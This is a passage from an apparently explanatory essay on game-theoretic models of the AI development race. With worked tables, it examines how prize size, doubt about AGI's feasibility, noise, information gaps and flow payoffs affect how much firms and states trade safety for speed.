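| 1,000 | 800 | 0 | **900** | 846 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0 | 540 | **652** |
| 100 | 40 | 100 | **70** | 64 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 700 | **728** |

Multiplying both payoffs by ten, as in the second row, doesn't change the lab's decision, because it has ten times as much to gain by winning but also ten times as much to lose in a disaster. The lab skips the test only when the winner's payoff grows and the loser's doesn't. So a forecast that AI will be worth trillions is not in itself a reason to skip safety tests.

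The last two rows show the limit of this reasoning. If a disaster also destroys things unrelated to the race, such as the lab's existing business or the lives of its staff, the size of the payoffs matters, because a big enough prize outweighs that fixed loss.

Doubt about whether AGI is possible also affects spending and safety decisions differently. If the chance that AGI is possible falls from 100 percent to 1 percent, spending in the Tullock contest falls to a hundredth of its previous level, because the firms pay for their effort whether or not there is a prize. In the table, the same change divides every figure by a hundred and alters none of the decisions, provided that the disaster, too, can happen only if AGI is possible. A lab that thinks AGI is unlikely may spend little on it, but has no more reason to be careful with what it does spend.

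### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this trade-off. In it, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to risk-taking. If μ is 0.1, a careless team can beat almost any careful one, but if μ is 10, carelessness gains a team very little.

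A disaster is worth 0 to everybody, a safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e. So e is the gap between winning and losing, as a fraction of the gap between winning and disaster. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, though it doesn't require any ill will. In the table above, e is 0.2 in the first two rows and 0.92 in the third, and it rises from 0.3 to 0.55 in the last two.

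How safe the teams are depends on what they know. Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, since the gap of e matters only if the AI is safe. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and it has now made that victory more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

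s = μ/(en)

or full safety if this comes to 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real AI teams were close to this position. The teams knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams gamble more than strong ones. A team with capability x chooses

s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1.

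If everybody knows everything, the strongest team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Write Δ for the lead, meaning the difference between the two teams' capabilities, and s for the leader's safety. To draw level, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to s − Δ, and that is also what it can expect if it goes on to win. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

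s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e when its lead is smaller than e, and full safety otherwise. With a lead of 0.2, safety is 0.4 if e is 0.5 and only 0.2 if e is 1. Doubling the gap between winning and losing halves the leader's safety.

The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows both |
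|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A smaller gap between winning and losing reduces the danger in every column, and so does a technology that rewards skill over risk-taking. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they then prepare for the average case. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind.

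Extra teams usually raise the risk. With five teams and μ and e both equal to 1, the probabilities rise to 80, 83 and 83 percent. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team rarely beats four others.

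Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used this model to study a pledge by AI developers to give away much of any enormous profit. Making winning less valuable does not by itself affect safety, because a factor common to the winner's and the loser's payoffs cancels. The pledge increases safety by narrowing the gap between those payoffs, since the losers care about some of the causes that receive the money. Suppose that e is 1, the winner gives away half, and the firms consider money going to those causes 40 percent as bad as disaster. The effective e falls to 0.625, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.32. For full safety, the firms would have to pledge about 87 percent. Bova and colleagues add that their results hold however unlikely the firms think the windfall is, as long as nobody can get it without risking disaster.

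### When nobody knows the gap

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows e. Suppose instead that none does, in an example that isn't in their paper. The lead is 0.2, as before, and e is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1. If the teams learn e only after the race, the runner-up can do no better than use the average, 0.7, so the leader's safety is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If they all learn e before choosing, the leader's safety is 0.5 when e is 0.4 and 0.2 when e is 1, an average of 0.35. Not knowing e therefore raises the probability of disaster from 65 to 71 percent.

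This happens because the formula divides by e, so a small gap adds more safety than a large gap takes away. But safety is capped at 1, which can reverse the result. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that e is 1, and that it is otherwise 0.1. The average is 0.19, which is less than the lead, so a leader who doesn't know e can maintain full safety. If everybody learns e first, average safety falls to 0.92, because safety is still 1 in nine cases out of ten but only 0.2 in the tenth.

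In both examples, a safe win is worth the same whatever e turns out to be. The expected-prize view concerns a more lopsided gamble. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that AI is an ordinary business, in which the winner gets 1 and the loser 0.9, and a 1 percent chance that it brings dominance, in which the winner gets 1,000 and the loser nothing. On average, the winner gets about 11 and the loser about 0.9, so e is 0.92 and the leader's safety is 0.22. If AI were certain to be an ordinary business, the leader would choose full safety.

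A 1 percent chance of dominance is therefore enough to raise the probability of disaster from zero to 78 percent. Either of two changes to the example would make the leader fully safe again. If the loser got 900 in the unlikely case, e would be 0.1. If a disaster also destroyed 100 that each team already had, e would be about 0.09. So the expected-prize argument holds only if the possible prize is large relative to everything a disaster would destroy.

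### Racing at a loss

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues for the other side of that comparison. It models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of disaster, or pause. A safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 1 − W, and disaster costs C, which can be far more than 1. Armstrong's e is then W/(1 + C). Even if the winner takes everything (W = 1), e is only 0.2 when disaster is four times as bad as winning is good (C = 4).

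Roussel and colleagues find that if C is high enough, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. At lower values of C, the front-runner may pause while the laggard races, using the pause as a chance to overtake. A smaller advantage for the winner can also lead both states to pause. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible can have the same effect, because neither state can then be sure that racing would win.

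Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the disaster makes no difference to a country's choice to deploy. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 50 to the first country to deploy it and nothing to the other, it is safe with probability 0.6, deploying it costs 3, and each country loses 100 in a disaster. The country that deploys can expect 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 − 3, which is −13. A country that lets its rival deploy bears the same risk of disaster without the prize, and can expect −40. Both figures include the same expected loss of 40, which cancels when a country compares them. If the disaster were twice as bad, the figures would be −53 and −80, and deploying would still be better by 27.

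Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, a country would deploy first for any prize above 5, although deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is above about 72. If the disaster causes a loss of 200, the prize must be above about 138 for deploying to have a positive expected value, but the country would still deploy first for any prize above 5. The problem gets worse if each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. A country that puts its rival's chance of a safe deployment at 0.5 can expect −50 by waiting, which increases the advantage of going first by 10 points.

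The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if a country waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival would wait too, holding back is worth 0, which is better than −13. If the rival would use the time to make its system safer, holding back is worth more than −40. Tan replies that models such as the RAND one describe the choice before a race begins, and that once it is under way, each side has to assume the other will accelerate. That assumption may fit a race's last weeks, but it excludes the possibility that a threat to everybody could change both sides' plans.

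Tan's remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the second country would have to receive 48 percent of AGI's value to keep both countries from deploying too early for their common good. The share is close to half because deployment is cheap, so even a modest advantage for the leader makes going first worthwhile.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies and relate it to the number of firms competing. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The expected value of reaching AGI, for the firm that does so, is positive up to a critical number of firms and negative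 above it, but firms race in both cases.

In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda said that a firm that leaves the market suffers as much from a catastrophe as one that stays, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It could also explain why some of them ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to keep up.

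More resources per firm, such as computing power, always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, extra computing power can also make AGI safer because firms put some of it into safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous when only a few firms are competing.

### How small a prize is enough

Firms can race recklessly even for a small prize if a slight advantage is enough to win. Polborn (2025) shows this in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, using a Tullock contest where each firm chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any firm's technology crosses an unknown threshold of power, disaster strikes everybody. A firm's chance of winning is its technology's power raised to an exponent α, divided by the sum of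 the same quantity for all firms. The higher α is, the more a small advantage in power improves a firm's chance of winning.

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth only 1 percent of what each would lose in a disaster. If α is 1, each firm will give up as much as 0.0025 percent of its chance of survival to become 1 percent more powerful. If α is 100, a firm with 1 percent more power has 2.7 to 1 odds of winning, and each firm will give up as much as 0.25 percent of its chance of survival for that advantage. However small the prize, every firm drops its restrictions completely if α is high enough. A forecast that AI companies are competing for modest profits is therefore not enough to predict a safe race.

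In Polborn's model, firms that disagree about the prize still end up with the same restrictions, because a firm that is stricter than its most reckless rival can loosen its own without adding to the danger. The firm that values winning most therefore sets the level for all of them. If one of two firms values winning a tenth as much as avoiding disaster and the other values the two equally, both will give up about 1.5 times as much survival for extra power as they would if they agreed on the midpoint. Opinions are bound to vary about a prize as unclear as AGI's, so the danger of the race will depend more on the most optimistic lab's opinion than on the average.

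Polborn's earlier paper reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms from the one with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, but only if the prize is small. In that case, a race between two firms is the most dangerous, because with more firms a bit of extra power is less likely to decide who wins. By Polborn's formula, a third firm makes the race safer when the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a disaster, and more dangerous when the gain is larger.

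### How much of the speed comes from the prize

These models don't show how much of the labs' haste comes from the prize. Gan tries to estimate this with the three simulated labs described earlier. When those labs race, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months instead of the 69 months they take under a common rule, and the probability of catastrophe rises from about 6 percent to about 75 percent. Gan attributes part of this gap to the contest for the prize and the rest to each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for the others.

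The share of the gap due to each of the two forces depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing it after each lab already bears the full danger of its own research closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. Neither order is more correct, because the forces multiply each other.

The answer changes if AI is less dangerous. When racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if Gan removes it second, an average of 44 percent. The prize is then the smaller of the two problems, and holding labs responsible for the harm they risk would narrow the gap more than reducing the prize.

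A head start gives a lab a moderate advantage in Gan's model. A lab with a year's lead over two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. If a head start mattered half as much, the labs would put 8 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability would be 81 percent. The value of a head start is the most important number in the model and one of the least certain, because nobody has measured it in the AI market.

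Labs in the model also offset part of any improvement in safety. If every lab has to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety research instead of 5 percent, the labs feel able to go faster, and research rises from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would reduce that probability to about 4 percent.

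One way to slow the labs without such a rule is for them to publish everything. If every lab released its findings on capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward together, so each would take into account all the danger it added. In this ideal case, labs acting alone choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research to themselves, which restores part of the contest, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The result is still surprising because many people consider open publication of AI research dangerous in itself.

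Restraint by a single lab does much less. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule brings. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down as well. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it, and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly three times that amount, so a little restraint by one lab has no effect on the others.

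All these percentages describe a scenario. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation published in August 2026. The forecasters wrote that they were "highly uncertain" about how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to control, and offered the numbers "for the sake of example". They also guessed that regulation based on outside risk assessments could reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treats that reduction as the result of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate the effect of safety research. Another assumption is that racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research.

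If the dangerous period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs settle on 50 percent. When its rivals choose 50 percent, a lab does better by either slowing almost to a stop or going as fast as it can, because in so short a period speed also reduces the time the lab is exposed to danger.

The calculation also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. The labs would then put more than half their computing power into research even if arriving early did not improve their chance of winning the prize, because they want the money sooner and most of the risk falls on others. As the probability falls from 25 percent towards that limit, the share of the gap that Gan can close by removing the contest drops from 69 percent to 58, then 35, and finally zero. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers find a median risk of only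 5 to 10 percent, and argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates. But anyone who disagrees can explain the labs' speed in this model without any contest for a prize.

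## The view that doubt about the goal slows the race

Doubt can make firms slow down if they learn more about the prize during the race or if some know more than others. The expected-prize argument leaves out both possibilities. Doubt can also slow a race by leaving more of the result to luck, because a firm gains less from cutting corners when speed has little effect on who wins.

### Years without success

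A long wait teaches the firms in Loury's race nothing, but firms that aren't sure they can reach the goal do learn from waiting.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a discovery is possible, and that if it is, the firms searching for it have a combined hazard rate of 0.2 a year. A possible discovery then has a probability of e^(−0.2t) of still being unmade after t years, which is 0.37 after five years. An impossible one is certain to be unmade. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the discovery is possible after five years of failure:

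(0.5 × 0.37)/(0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.27

After ten years it is 0.12.

Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, built this kind of learning into a race. As time passes without success, the firms in their model become more pessimistic, spend less on research and may drop out. Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, found an exact formula for effort in a similar race. Each firm's effort equals the effort it would make if it were sure the discovery was possible, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to the discovery being possible.

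Firms that search less also learn less from failing. Suppose two firms would have a combined hazard rate of 0.2 if they were sure of the goal, and the interest rate is zero. Under Hussain's formula, they start at half that effort and keep cutting back, so their belief in the goal falls only to 0.39 after five years.

Firms become discouraged sooner when they have more rivals. With five firms instead of two, each starts with a third more effort because of the added competition. But after five years without success, their belief that the goal is achievable has fallen to 0.24, and each puts in about a fifth less effort than a firm in a two-firm race would. Together, the five firms still do about twice as much research as the two.

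Doubt also keeps some firms from entering. If the prize is 100 and joining the race costs 10, five firms join when they are sure of the goal and three when they give it a 50 percent chance. Below 30 percent, fewer than two join.

Hussain's example of a doubtful goal is cold fusion. In 1989 two scientists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, most of them failed, and research shrank to a few persistent groups. In Hussain's model, effort also eventually settles at a low but steady level. This result depends on the unusual assumption that the prize grows at the rate of interest until someone wins it. With a constant prize and no interest, effort would dwindle towards zero.

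AI development hasn't followed this pattern, because the labs have had plenty of success along the way. It is harder to say whether those successes are steps towards AGI. A firm can only count the years without success if it knows what success would be, and there is no agreed definition of AGI.

### When a rival makes progress

A rival's breakthrough can reverse a firm's pessimism about a project, even if that pessimism has grown for years. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, pointed out that when a competitor completes an intermediate stage, a firm falls further behind, which lowers its chance of winning, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it thought. If the good news outweighs the bad, the firm that is behind speeds up.

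Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, worked out when this happens in a two-stage race. Neither of the two firms knows whether the project is viable, but completing the first stage proves that it is. Suppose a firm can pay 1 per period for a 10 percent chance of completing a stage if the project is viable. Once one firm has completed the first stage, its advantage is so great that the other gives up unless the final product is worth more than about 33.

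This affects how long the firms are willing to search. A firm keeps trying until its estimate of the chance that the project is viable falls to 45 percent if the product is worth 32, but gives up sooner, at 57 percent, if the product is worth 33. The slightly more valuable product is less attractive to look for because the firm that makes the first breakthrough will still have to compete with its rival for the rest of the race. Each firm also has a reason to hold back and let the other pay to find out whether the project is viable.

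Dosis and Muthoo use superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, to illustrate the effect of a breakthrough. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller announced that a ceramic could superconduct at 35 kelvin, which had seemed impossible. Another team soon reached about 90 kelvin, and hundreds of scientists joined the search.

So pessimism can slow a race for years without ending it. But a restart requires that someone has kept working and that the others hear of the success. In Song and Zhao's (2018) *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, firms can hide their intermediate results. A firm announces an early success because it wants the credit before its rival can claim a share. It keeps a later success secret, hoping that its discouraged rival is about to quit, so a rival that has almost given up never gets the news that would have kept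 it going.

An AI lab can keep a result secret for a while, but not if it wants to sell the product, as the release of o1 showed. Doubt about feasibility therefore does little to slow the AI race unless all the leading labs get stuck at about the same time.

### When luck decides who wins

If luck largely decides the winner, cutting corners barely improves a lab's chances and may not be worth the danger. This is the main way uncertainty encourages restraint in Roussel and colleagues' model, where two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause.

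If one state is ahead by Δ and both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

The parameter σ measures how noisy the race is. When σ is close to zero, the state that is ahead almost always wins, and when it is large, the result is nearly a coin toss. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in effective capability, and the 15 percent risk of disaster arises only if that state wins. As before, a safe win is worth 1, losing reduces that by W, and a disaster brings a loss of C.

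For two equal states, P is 0.5 when they make the same choice. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/σ)). That is about 95 percent when σ is 0.05, but only 57 percent when σ is 0.5.

A state whose rival pauses should also pause if

C > W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/0.15 − 1

where P is now that state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival races, the state should still pause if

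C > 0.85W(1 − P)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)/0.15 − 1

The table applies these conditions to two equal states when the loser gets nothing (W = 1).

| Noise (σ) | Chance of winning by racing against a state that pauses | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | C above 2.2 | C above 53 |
| 0.1 | 82% | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 68% | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
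| 0.5 | 57% | Any C | Any C |

In the first row, a state that can't trust its rival should race unless disaster is more than 53 times as bad as winning is good. In the last row, it should pause even if disaster is no worse than losing. Racing against a state that pauses there gives it a 57 percent chance of winning and an 85 percent chance that the win is safe, so its expected payoff is about 0.49, compared with 0.5 if it pauses.

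Noise also matters when one state is ahead. Suppose σ is 0.1, disaster is twice as bad as winning is good, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both raced or both paused. The leader then pauses whatever the other state does. The laggard races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. With the same lead in capability but a σ of 0.5, racing raises the laggard's chance only from 40 to about 48 percent, and both states pause.

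In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ measures how little a difference in capability matters to the result. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one side always wins, however large σ is. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible would make the stakes smaller without changing either state's choice, as in the earlier example of the skipped test.

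An unknown finishing date doesn't necessarily make the race noisier in this sense. In Loury's race, a firm with twice its rival's hazard rate wins two times out of three, whether the discovery takes two years on average or twenty. A race can therefore reward speed even when its finishing date is very uncertain. Whether luck restrains AI labs depends on how much faster a lab becomes by skipping safety work and how much that improves its chance of winning, and nobody has measured either.

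In the model, a state that "pauses" can still win, and it always wins safely. If both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, so a mutual pause is closer to an agreement to build it carefully than to an agreement not to build it. This assumes that enough care removes all the danger. If some danger remained, pausing would look less attractive than it does in the table.

### When only one side knows the prize

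The expected-prize argument works equally well whether both firms know the value of the prize or neither does, because their average spending in a Tullock contest is the same in both cases. But Wärneryd (2003), in *Information in conflicts*, showed that they spend less if only one knows the value.

The solution for a prize with two possible values appears in a later survey, Wärneryd's *Informational Aspects of Conflict* (2010). Call the values L and H, and let q be the probability of H. As long as the two values aren't too far apart for their probabilities, the uninformed firm spends

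(q√H + (1 − q)√L)²/4

Suppose that the prize is equally likely to be 40 or 160. If both firms or neither knew which, they would spend 25 each on average. With only one informed, both average 22.5:

| | Prize is 40 | Prize is 160 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed firm spends | 7.5 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| Uninformed firm spends | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Uninformed firm's chance of winning | 75% | 37.5% | 56% |

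The uninformed firm wins more often, but mostly when the prize is small. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the person who wins an object of uncertain value has probably overestimated it. A sensible bidder therefore bids less, and the uninformed firm likewise competes less hard.

The effect is much larger for the kind of gamble that the expected-prize argument relies on. In the earlier example, the prize has a 99 percent chance of being 20 and a 1 percent chance of being 10,000. Two equally informed firms would each spend about 30 on average. If only one firm knows the prize's value, both spend about 7 on average. When the prize is 10,000, the informed firm spends 264 and almost always wins, so the other firm has little reason to spend heavily on a large prize it would hardly ever get.

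This could apply to AI if one lab knew much more than the others about what coming first would be worth, for example because it had seen from its unreleased models how quickly AI could improve itself. But the others would then have a strong reason to find out. In the example with prizes of 40 and 160, each firm can expect a profit of 25 if neither knows the prize's value. If only one firm learns it, that firm can expect 32.5 and its rival 22.5. As Wärneryd notes, both firms would therefore seek the information, although they gain nothing on average once both have it. Their average spending would then return to 25 each.

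The result also depends on luck playing some part in the contest. Wärneryd (2013), in *Common-value contests with asymmetric information*, found that informed and uninformed firms win equally often in contests where the firm that makes the greater effort always wins.

### When nobody knows the odds

In all of these examples, the firms face risk rather than ambiguity. A pessimistic firm spends less on an ambiguous prize, as in the opening examples. But not every firm is pessimistic, and a firm may be unsure about its rivals as well as the prize.

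Kelsey and Melkonyan (2018), in *Contests with ambiguity*, studied contests in which the players don't know the odds of what their opponents will do. They found that this ambiguity can raise or lower effort, depending on whether optimism or pessimism dominates. They suggest that ambiguity could explain why people in contest experiments often bid more than standard theory predicts. An AI race may attract optimists in particular, since people who expect to lose have less reason to start a lab.

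*Contests with Ambiguous Prizes* (Deck, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a contestant responds both to its own uncertainty about the prize and to how it expects its rival to feel about that uncertainty, and that these responses have opposite effects. In a laboratory experiment, people invested significantly less when the prize was ambiguous than when it was risky.

That seems to support the view that an unclear goal slows a race. But participants in the experiment also invested more when the prize was risky than when it was certain. Going from a certain prize to an ambiguous one therefore combines the increase from adding risk with the decrease from making the odds unknown. People's dislike of unknown odds doesn't by itself mean that they will compete less for a vague prize than for a definite one.

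### Letting a rival take the risk

A lab may also be unsure whether its technology is safe, and it can find out by letting someone else use a similar technology first. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or later. Deploying now reveals whether the system is safe. A firm that waits can watch what happens to its rival and can also test its own system in private, though the test may miss a danger.

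Suppose the two firms' systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 60 percent chance that they are unsafe. A safe system earns 1 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs 1 and is then withdrawn. If both firms deploy together, they share the income or the loss. If one firm deploys first and its system is safe, that firm keeps most of the market when the other arrives. The table gives each firm's expected profit.

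| First firm's later market share | Dangers that the test detects | What the firms do | What would be best for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | Both wait (**0.07** each) | Both deploy (**0.10** each) |
| 60% | 90% | Both wait (**0.14** each) | Both wait (**0.14** each) |
| 90% | 75% | Both deploy (**0.10** each) | Both deploy (**0.10** each) |
| 90% | 90% | Both deploy (**0.10** each) | Both wait (**0.14** each) |

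In the first row, coming first isn't worth much. If its rival deploys, a firm can expect 0.16 if it waits to see what happens and 0.10 if it deploys too. If its rival waits, it can expect only 0.04 from deploying alone. Each firm therefore waits for the other to deploy first, and neither does.

In the last row, the test is good enough that both firms would profit from waiting for the result. But a firm that lets its rival go first can expect only 0.04, while one that goes first alone can expect 0.16, so both deploy too early. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If the probability of danger rises from 60 to 62 percent, each firm would rather wait if it expects the other to wait, but would otherwise still deploy. They may then rush only because each fears missing out.

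Both problems are more likely when the firms' systems are more similar. A rival's experience is then more informative, which is a reason to wait, but a firm with a safe system is also more likely to face a competitor with one. As the probability of danger rises, the firms go from deploying too early to waiting too long, and eventually neither would deploy even if they decided together.

"Too long" here means too long to maximize the firms' profits. The firms bear only part of the harm that an unsafe system causes. Choi and colleagues find that the public is best off when neither firm deploys in the first period, provided that the total harm is large enough and the two periods are about equally important. The firms' reluctance to go first can therefore benefit the public.

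Waiting for a rival to deploy first makes sense only if the rival's failure wouldn't harm the firm that waits. Suppose an unsafe system reduced each firm's payoff by 1, whichever firm deployed it. In the first row, a firm whose rival deployed would expect −0.44 if it waited and −0.20 if it deployed too. As in Tan's model, it would suffer any disaster either way, so it might as well compete for the market. Doubt about safety can therefore encourage patience when the danger is a faulty product that a company can withdraw, but not when it is a catastrophe that harms everyone.

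### Why a slower race may be no safer

These models mostly explain why firms would spend less or wait longer, not why they would invest more in safety. In the models of Hussain and Wärneryd, firms decide only how much effort to put into winning. If doubt about AGI led a lab to cut its research budget, the money could go to safety, but it could just as well go to another product or back to investors. Choi and colleagues address safety more directly, because firms in their model can use a delay for testing, but they note that the model leaves out investment in safety.

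Doubt about feasibility can even reduce the safety budget, since work on controlling AGI is useful only if somebody can build AGI. Suppose a lab spends 30 units of its budget on making its AI more capable and 10 on keeping it under control. If it loses confidence in the goal and halves both amounts, it will progress more slowly but still devote a quarter of its spending to safety. The lab would be no more careful, though outside researchers would have longer to prepare, which might be a benefit.

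A smaller prize also gives a firm less to protect. Suppose a lab expects to be worth 100 if it avoids disaster, and a safety test costs 4 and lowers the probability of disaster by 5 percentage points. The test saves 5 on average, so it is worth paying for. If the lab expects to be worth only 60, the test saves 3 on average and the lab does better without it. In the earlier case, the test slowed the lab down and lowered its chance of winning, a loss that shrank along with the payoffs, whereas the price of this test stays at 4.

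The effect of doubt on safety therefore depends on which of a lab's beliefs it changes. A lab has less reason to cut corners if it now thinks second place is nearly as good as first, or that going faster will hardly improve its chances of winning. If doubt only lowers the value it places on the whole project, it may spend less on everything, including safety.

People can rush towards a goal even when it is in serious doubt. According to Hussain, the Utah scientists announced cold fusion after a single experiment, without checking the result, because they had heard that a rival team was close to the same discovery.

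## The view that a race without an end gives no one a reason to stop

A firm that doubts there is a prize at the end of a race may still want to hurry, because a firm with better technology usually earns more along the way. Economists use the term "flow payoff" for income that a firm earns continuously from its current position. If AI development has no finish line, labs can compete only for flow payoffs, and they never reach a point where they can relax. On this view, an endless race is worse than a race for a prize. But a continuing race also gives each firm time to respond to its rival's actions, which can make restraint possible.

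### A prize at the end and income on the way

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with both a final prize and a payoff in every round. Two teams race to complete W rounds of development, and the first to finish wins a prize B. In each round they also divide a market income b in proportion to their speed. A safe team pays a cost c per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed s, so it needs only W/s rounds. If it cuts corners throughout, it has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

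In the main example, the prize (B) is 10,000 and the market income (b) is 4 a round. Spread over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, which is 25 times the market income. Spread over 10,000 rounds, it is worth 1 a round, a quarter of the market income.

Two safe teams finish together, and each earns per round

B/(2W) + b/2 − c

Two unsafe teams divide the same market but reach the prize sooner. If nobody catches them cutting corners, each can expect

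(1 − p)(sB/(2W) + b/2)

With 100 rounds, these come to 51 and 77(1 − p), so if p is above 34 percent, the teams do better when both are safe.

To predict what teams will do, Han and colleagues imagine a population of 100 teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start out safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. The last column of the table gives the risk above which conditionally safe teams earn more than unsafe ones in a population split evenly between the two.

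| Rounds to the prize | Prize per round | Teams earn more if all are safe | Conditional safety tends to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | p above 34% | p above 77% |
| 10,000 | 1 | p above 45% | p above 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | p above 50% | p above 25% |

In the short race, teams that face a risk between 34 and 77 percent copy each other into unsafe development, although all of them would earn more by being safe. Han and colleagues argue that regulators should restrain teams in this range. At lower risks teams gain by rushing, and at higher risks they are careful without regulation. With 10,000 rounds, the conflict between what teams do and what would earn them more almost disappears. With a million rounds it is reversed, and at risks between 25 and 50 percent safety spreads even though the teams would earn more if they all cut corners. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should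 then encourage risk-taking.

How far away the finish line is matters because it determines what a team can do about an unsafe rival. Leaving aside the chance of disaster, an unsafe team in the 100-round race earns 152.4 a round against a team that is always safe. Against a conditionally safe team, which becomes unsafe one round later, it earns 152.0. Retaliation barely lowers its income because it keeps its head start and takes the whole prize. In the million-round race, the same retaliation lowers its income from 2.4 to 2.0 a round. Nearly all of that income comes from the market, where its rival can win back a share in every round.

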